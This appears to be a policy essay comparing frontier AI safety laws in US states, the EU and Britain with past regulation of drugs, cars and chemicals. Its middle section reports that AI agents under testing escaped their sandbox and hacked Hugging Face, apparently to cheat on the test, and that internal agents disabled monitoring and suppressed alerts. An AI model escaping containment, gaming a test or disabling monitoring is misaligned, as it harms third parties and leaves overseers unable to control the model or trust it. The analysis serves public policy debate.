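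In 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the outside bodies that would check AI developers. As first drafted, SB 813 let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a bill for a public register of AI auditors. Such laws could increase the supply of competent auditors, but a register doesn't require anyone to hire them. In November 2026, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) still described outside audits as Illinois's addition to the other states' rules.

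Newsom has since moved some way towards the bill he vetoed. In autumn 2026 he signed an executive order that called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state also recommended legislation on safety standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency responses.

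### New York's rewritten act

Two Democrats, Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In June 2025 it passed the Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. The Senate had 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it.

The version that passed kept a main feature of SB 1047, its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with rules like California's. The amended act drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies still have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

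Hochul's version does strengthen oversight in one respect, by creating a state office to supervise the large developers. A centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. At the launch, Hochul described a national model that puts communities above corporations, The Paypers reports, but her version omits the part of the original act that was strictest on companies.

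In both states, the governor did more than the Republican minority to weaken the rules. This may be because voters hold a governor responsible for the economy, whereas a legislator can build a reputation on a single bill. The economic stakes were especially high in California by 2026. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Colorado's governor also had doubts about his state's AI law, which suggests that governors' reluctance isn't specific to laws on catastrophic risk.

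### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws with the least opposition. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate approved SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026. Given the number of Democrats in each chamber, at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for it. Eleven of the bill's 91 sponsors were Republicans, including the party's leaders in both chambers. Seven of the eight Republican senators who sponsored it signed on after the Senate had voted, so their sponsorship is better evidence that the bill was politically safe to support than that they helped to pass it.

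The main House sponsor of SB 315, the Democrat Daniel Didech, had earlier tried to combine frontier safety with child protection, a more popular cause. His *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have covered frontier developers and large chatbot providers, and required published plans for public safety and child protection. SB 315 leaves out child protection, and it passed the House with no votes against it, even though campaigners often assume that a measure against catastrophe must be attached to a more popular issue to pass.

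The bill's content may explain this better than any change in views on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade association TechNet raised objections. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators amended it to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that favours regulation. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Most of the other duties already applied in California or were about to apply in New York, so they cost the companies little extra.

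The law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The state receives a redacted report.

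Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks. That mostly means checking whether the company has followed its own plan, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes. Suppose a company's framework says it will delay a model that helps novices make a pathogen in more than 40% of trials. If the company releases a model that does so in 50% of trials, the auditor should report this. But if the result is 35%, the company has followed its framework, and the auditor has no power to say that the limit should have been 5%.

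Such an audit is still useful, because a promise means more when an outsider checks it. Companies may respond by promising less, but they would have to publish the weaker promise and explain the change. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that ordinary auditors may know little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits. Didech was more optimistic, citing small specialist firms and the large accounting companies.

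The Illinois vote is similar to the one in Idaho, where Republicans accepted requirements to publish documents more readily than a test a product could fail. The Illinois bill, SB 315, goes further than the Idaho law, but neither sets a safety standard that a model has to meet.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act also passed with support from the centre-right, social democrats, liberals and Greens. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The strongest resistance to rules on general-purpose models had come from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which proposed codes of conduct instead in November 2023. Germany's government, with a social democratic chancellor and a Green economics minister, was hardly hostile to regulation, but France and Germany each had a promising AI developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

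The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets out these duties in more detail. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it from the market.

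Britain is the clearest counterexample to the idea that parties that favour regulation will regulate frontier AI once they hold power. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the party then won a majority of more than 150 seats. By September 2026 the government still hadn't announced a bill. It had the votes to pass one, but probably put attracting investment and keeping on good terms with Washington first. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but by agreement with the companies.

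### The Trump administration's voluntary measures

The Trump administration, which tried to block state AI laws, has also taken its own steps against catastrophic risk. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI safety that includes a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The review concentrates on cybersecurity. It may not be entirely voluntary in practice, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

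The September accord with six companies also went beyond general promises. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House and the companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and should have announced how it will ensure that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

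If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. That would count against the view that only governments that favour regulation will act. But a company that misses the deadline pays no fine, and the White House can drop the accord when it becomes inconvenient. The companies may also have signed partly because binding laws were spreading, in which case the states deserve some of the credit.

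### The laws side by side

The table includes SB 1047 for comparison, although it never became law. The state entries come mainly from Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The last column combines Trump's June order with the September accord.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | Federal order and accord |
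|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Usually over 10²⁵ operations | New frontier models |
| Company threshold | None | Over $500 million revenue for most duties | Same | Same | None | Six companies signed the accord |
| Testing | Developer assesses risk of critical harm | Developer follows its own framework | Same | Same | Developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial tests | Voluntary government review |
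| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No yearly audit; the code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | By 31 December 2026, voluntary |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay | None among the agreed dates |
| Internal use before release | Safeguards from before training | Framework must cover it | Same | Same, with regular summaries to the state | Limited, as the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market | Controls on what models can access |
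| Power to stop development | Developer must be able to shut a model down; the state could ask a court to intervene | None | None | None | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but only once it is on the market | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

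The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. So these laws address the dangers that worry effective altruists, and mostly don't cover jobs, bias or electricity bills.

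Their penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk at most $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, for a violation in California. In the EU it would risk up to $600 million. A $1 million fine might still embarrass a company in front of its investors and customers, but it's unlikely to affect whether the company delays a model by three months.

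Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws essentially a national framework, so it matters less that the other 47 states have done little.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case for these laws because it involved a loss of control but caused no known deaths. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the company's account, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with refusals weakened for the test. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would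 help them cheat on the test.

According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI announced its own part on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

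| Measure | In force in July 2026? | Did it cover a model under test? | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Partly, through the rules on internal use | OpenAI to follow its own framework, and perhaps to report the incident within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No, starts January 2027 | Partly, as in California | Much the same, with a report within 72 hours |
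| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts in 2027 and 2028 | Partly, as in California | As in New York, and from 2028 a yearly check that OpenAI followed its framework |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | Probably the released model; the unreleased one is doubtful | Steps to reduce systemic risk, and probably an incident report |
| SB 1047 | No, because of the veto | Yes, from before training | A safety protocol, a means of shutdown and a report within 72 hours |
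| June executive order | Yes, but voluntary | Possibly, as part of a review | Nothing |
| September accord | No, signed later | Yes, through internal controls | Nothing binding |

Only California's law was both in force and enforceable, and it isn't clear that it obliged OpenAI to report anything. The states' definitions of a "critical safety incident" are nearly identical. In the Illinois text, an incident counts if it meets one of four conditions:

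1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

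Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third conditions. The damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, which rules out the second and leaves only the fourth. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. But a lawyer for the company could argue that finding a gap in its controls isn't the same as deceiving it.

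People outside the courts disagree about this too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control", arguing that the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them with a badly designed reward. She may be right about the cause, but if a company can lose track of hundreds of agents for days for that reason, the public is in danger whatever we call it. A law that makes reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive invites this argument just when an incident needs to be reported.

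The definition of an incident is a more general problem for a law meant to produce evidence. Most near misses involve no deaths and no proven deception, so a company could leave nearly all of them unreported without breaking the rule on incidents. California told the court that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and some may have been trivial. Ziosi also thinks California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

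Some later discoveries fit the fourth condition better. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The request is good evidence that the law doesn't clearly require this now. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have covered models from before training began.

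Even SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in. It allowed developers to evaluate dangerous models, as any sensible law must, and required them to be able to shut a model down. But OpenAI could have shut down its agents in July if it had known what they were doing. California alleges that for weeks the company missed or ignored signs that agents were outside the test environment. Rules on monitoring and isolation would have helped more than a shutdown requirement, if someone had checked that the company followed them.

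The EU's rules could have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol because that model was already public. The EU's code of practice asks companies to manage risks over a model's whole life and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is less certain that these duties apply to unreleased models, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, including the months when developers of the most dangerous models understand them least.

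### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, the Democrat Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The two claims rest on much older kinds of law, a statute against unfair competition and the rule against public nuisances, which are the only laws cited on the first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests and knowingly used a flawed environment.

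The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could count many more, for instance by treating every misled customer as a separate violation. The state also asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. Ordering changes could do more for safety than the penalties, because the order might govern how OpenAI tests its next models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

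Bonta's description of the attack is close to what titotal expected from the left. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blaming a culture that puts growth before safety. A voter who thinks extinction is nonsense could agree with him. So hostility to corporate recklessness can lead to action on loss of control, even when the official who acts refuses to describe it that way.

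Republican officials have also pursued the case. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a group from 15 states, including Texas, Alabama and Utah, that has demanded information from OpenAI (CNA, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). In September, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Prosecutors from both parties seem interested in a break-in at a company, perhaps because it resembles an ordinary crime.

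In September Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the three state laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with independent verification. In KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they say they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. They didn't claim that their laws had dealt with the problem, and their request for a voluntary pact makes it hard to regard those laws as sufficient.

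### Stronger bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, a power no state law provides. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before release. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models.

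The third, a House draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. It would therefore cover the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research done by AI. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, wrote the draft with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It was the only one of the three with Republican backing.

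Anthropic has circulated a milder draft bill of its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Requiring a court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the government would have to prove its case about a model that the company understands better than anyone else.

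Trump could veto any of these. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The new Congress will have 56 Democratic senators and, by Lau and colleagues' count, at least 259 Democratic representatives. Even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a majority that large is more likely for whistleblower protection, incident reports and perhaps kill switches than for a strong bill on frontier safety. The first two would largely extend California's existing requirements to the whole country.

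The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it, government evaluators might not begin work inside the companies until July 2028, six months after the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

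## What general pressure for regulation produced for drugs, cars, chemicals and nuclear power

California's frontier safety law has been in force for about a year and New York's has yet to start, so it is too early to measure their effects. Older American laws on drugs, cars, industrial chemicals and nuclear power date back decades, so their effects are easier to judge. For each, this section describes what people were demanding in general, what event or evidence made the demand specific, what the law then required, and what its benefits and drawbacks were.

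These four cases are well known, have long records and range from fairly clear success to fairly clear disappointment. They are not a random sample, and Congress passed a law in every one, so we can't use them to estimate how often public pressure fades without producing anything. The main laws also date from 1954 to 1976, when the parties in Congress were less divided than they are now.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule. Suppose two laws worked well and two badly, and we look for a condition present in both successes and absent from both failures. A condition that had nothing to do with success, and was as likely to be present as absent each time, would still have a 1 in 16 chance of fitting. Someone who tried ten such conditions, each independent of the others, would have a 48% chance of finding at least one that fitted.

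### Drugs: a campaign about prices meets thalidomide

In the late 1950s the main public complaint about medicines was their cost. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes drug prices as a growing source of economic stress. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, began hearings on the industry. According to a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. A former medical director of a drug company testified that drug companies, unlike most industries, sold many of their failures as well as their successes.

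Congress had passed the law then in force in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 people. A company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, the company could start selling.

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she thought the tests inadequate. But the 1938 law hardly regulated drugs still being tested. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and that about 20,000 patients took the drug, including 624 reported as pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets in early pregnancy had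 babies with deformities. Their doctors had no legal duty to tell them that the drug was experimental.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962 without a vote against them in either chamber. The main changes were these:

- A company had to prove that a new drug was effective for its intended use, as well as safe.
- It could not sell the drug until the FDA had approved it, however long that took.
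- It had to submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop them, and the rules required the subjects' consent.
- Its promotion could claim only the effects it had established before the FDA, and had to summarise the side effects.

Government contractors also reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to check whether they worked, as the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes.

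Kefauver had also wanted companies to license their patents to competitors, which would have addressed high prices directly, but Congress dropped that proposal, so the public got little relief from its original complaint. That complaint did, however, lead to a sponsor, three years of hearings and a draft bill, all of which were ready when the disaster came. This is some encouragement for people who hope that anger about jobs and data centres will lead to rules on catastrophic AI risk. But the outcome also depended heavily on chance, since the bill would probably not have passed without thalidomide.

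The 1962 drug law only partly addressed the thalidomide disaster. Its requirement to prove efficacy came from Kefauver's complaint about worthless drugs, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. A Cato Institute article (2024) cites two drug researchers who think the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide, because laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger, and a trial of ordinary size might not have detected the harm to babies. They may be right about approval for sale, but the American victims got the drug from loosely supervised trials, and the 1962 law did tighten the rules on those.

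### What the drug law cost

The best-known evaluation is by Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. His argument has three steps.

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula not sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model the number of new drugs based on how many prescriptions people bought, how much they spent on doctors, and how many drugs already existed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the 1962 law.

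Peltzman then used the prices and market shares of new drugs to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth. He put the lost consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay, at $300–400 million a year. He estimated that weaker price competition from having fewer new drugs cost buyers another $50 million.

Finally, he looked for money saved by not buying useless drugs. If false claims had fooled doctors before 1962, doctors should have stopped prescribing the bad drugs as they gained experience. But the new drugs of 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after both one year and four years. With pessimistic assumptions and ratings from the American Medical Association, he could raise his estimate of the savings to $100–150 million a year, though he thought the true figure was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the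 $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

The weakest claim is that the law caused the entire shortfall. The model rests on 15 annual observations and counts anything else that changed around 1962 as an effect of the law. Thalidomide alone might have made companies more cautious. That caution is less likely to explain the entire shortfall, because Britain had thalidomide victims too, yet the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

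The medical association's ratings are also more favourable to the law than Peltzman's conclusion is. He counted 16 of the 80 rated drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The proportion of poor drugs fell from 20% to just under 10%, although a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

The paperwork grew. Seidman gives figures from the company Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Critics cited by the Cato Institute put the cost of developing a drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon write in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation also became more concentrated in large companies. Capture theory would predict this concentration, although Peltzman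 himself found it hard to see the law as a disguised cartel.

### The replies to Peltzman

The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973, chaired by Gaylord Nelson. It pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for the earlier fall. A better reply was that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. If so, the country had lost mostly minor products. Peltzman later objected that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change.

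Nelson and his staff also rejected sales as a measure of a drug's value, because doctors often prescribe badly. This argument would undermine both of Peltzman's dollar estimates. But as Seidman notes, it is an odd defence of the 1962 law, which controls drug companies rather than doctors.

The senator repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman said he was no pharmacologist but mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries drug by drug and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the extra caution. The FDA took Wardell's findings more seriously. Its staff admitted that the agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and several blamed a single official who distrusted everything the companies told him. In 1974 the head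 of its drugs bureau retracted the claim that Americans were missing nothing. However, practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, which strengthened the case for caution, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Officials had a reason to be slow to approve drugs. An FDA commissioner said he could not find a single congressional hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug. A patient injured by a drug can testify before a committee, but a family will probably never know that a relative died because a drug came three years late.

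Peltzman's 1973 estimate also leaves out the law's effect on safety. He analysed that separately and, by Seidman's account, concluded that the law had so far neither produced significant safety benefits nor delayed any extraordinary advance. Seidman calls this analysis "highly speculative", which is hard to avoid for an event that happens once in a generation. Suppose the law prevented one disaster every 20 years that would have disabled 5,000 American children, an average of 250 a year. A net cost of $400 million a year would then be $1.6 million per child in 1970 dollars. The 5,000 is invented, but Peltzman's tax looks different when weighed against a safety benefit.

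### Cars: a hazard that engineers could measure

Deaths inside American cars and light trucks rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. Until then most safety campaigns had told people to drive better. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of the cars. General Motors had private detectives follow Nader, which helped to make him famous, and its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September, again without a vote against it in either chamber.

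By this time doctors and engineers knew a lot about what injures people in a crash: the steering column, the windscreen, the instrument panel, or the road if the door flies open. Legislators could therefore ask for specific requirements. The Act told a new federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to set standards that were practicable, met a safety need and used objective terms. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, so a new model doesn't need government approval before sale.

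NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* claims that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The method behind such figures is clearest in Kahane's earlier estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, which worked backwards from actual deaths. Suppose that 381 drivers died in head-on crashes while wearing seat belts in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Earlier crash studies had found that air bags cut the risk for such drivers by 25.3%, so without them about 510 would have died. Without seat belts as well, the number would have been 879, and if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, it would have been 1,000, so the three devices together saved 619 lives.

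Seat belts account for more than half of Kahane's total. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, as states began to require people to wear belts. The federal standard put belts in cars, but much of its value depended on these state laws.

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimated that vehicle safety equipment cost just over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019, in 2019 dollars. They put the benefits at $17.3 trillion including quality of life, or $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses such as medical care and lost work. Excluding equipment that manufacturers adopted voluntarily, they attributed $586 billion of the costs and $2.27 trillion of the economic benefits to federal safety standards, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1.

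NHTSA probably claims too much in its press release, because voluntary equipment produced 37% of the broader benefits. If deaths divide in the same way, the rules prevented roughly 540,000 of the 860,000 deaths. NHTSA is also assessing its own rules. Still, the economic benefits of the rules would exceed the costs even if NHTSA had overstated those benefits by a factor of three.

### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

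Peltzman's more radical objection, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), was that people who feel safer drive less carefully. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the compulsory safety equipment, but he found that drivers' responses had offset virtually all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that the rules saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

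Kahane's method can't refute this because it assumes people would have driven the same way without the equipment. He calls the result a hypothetical estimate and accepts that rising deaths might have led the public to demand stricter licensing or lower speed limits.

Other researchers have tested Peltzman's claim by looking at deaths among people outside the car, who gain nothing from the driver's belt and should die more often if belts make drivers reckless. Crandall and Graham, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), found some sign that riskier driving offset the benefit of regulation, but still a large net saving of lives. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), compared states that passed belt laws at different dates. They found fewer deaths among occupants and no significant rise among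 other people, although belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. People probably do respond to safety devices, as Peltzman argued, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

His concern about pedestrians has held up better, though for a different reason. All but about 3,000 of the 613,501 people in Kahane's total were inside a car or light truck. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports pedestrian and cyclist deaths at a 30-year high and notes that several other countries require equipment to protect pedestrians. This could happen without seat belts making drivers more reckless, because the original standards treated the hazard mainly as harm to people in the car and did much less for anyone else.

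### The retreat to recalls

*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) describes how NHTSA, after its early success, turned from writing ambitious standards to ordering recalls of defective cars. In 1972 a federal court blocked its rule on automatic crash protection because the test dummy wasn't specified objectively enough. The agency then allowed manufacturers to meet its requirements with a device that stopped the engine from starting until people had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring it.

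Recalls were safer for the agency because courts usually upheld them and the public liked to see a company held responsible for its mistake. But a recall comes after people have bought the car, and Mashaw and Harfst saw little evidence that recalls did much for safety. The agency first proposed requiring air bags in 1969, but they became compulsory in all new passenger cars only with the 1998 models. The recall work had problems too. The Congressional Research Service reports that inspectors found faults in NHTSA's defect investigations in 2015 and again in 2018.

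General pressure for regulation didn't prevent this retreat and may have encouraged it. A voter who wants the government to be tough on car companies will welcome a recall of a million cars, but is unlikely to notice the lack of a crash protection standard.

### Chemicals: a law that left the old products alone

The environmental movement of the early 1970s wanted government to control poisons in general. Evidence then accumulated about particular chemicals. Plastics workers exposed to vinyl chloride developed a rare liver cancer, and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), used in electrical equipment, turned up in fish and in human milk. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, which banned the manufacture of PCBs by name and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate most other industrial chemicals.

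The EPA's power over chemicals was limited. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before making a new chemical, but didn't have to test it first. About 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there unless the agency acted. To order tests on one of them, the EPA usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which is difficult without tests. The Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of these chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

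Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos caused cancer, but the EPA still struggled to ban it. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency issued a rule to phase out most products containing asbestos, which it expected to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450–800 million. A federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the judges held that it had not properly considered anything milder than a ban. They also criticised the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitutes. For example, the ban might cause road deaths if brakes without asbestos worked less well.

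The court raised valid concerns about substitutes and some of the products. By the EPA's figures, the ban on asbestos roofing shingles would have cost more than $70 million per life saved. But the court imposed such a heavy burden of proof that the agency attempted no other ban of this kind for 25 years. Asbestos use still fell by more than 95% between 1973 and 2000. Lawsuits, workplace rules and public fear probably caused most of that decline.

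Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, by 403 votes to 12 in the House. By then manufacturers wanted a stronger federal law, partly because states had begun to pass their own and customers no longer trusted the old one. The new law removed the "least burdensome" test, set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, and required the EPA to decide on each new chemical before production. It also overrode some state restrictions. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that Americans still imported, 35 years after its first attempt at a ban.

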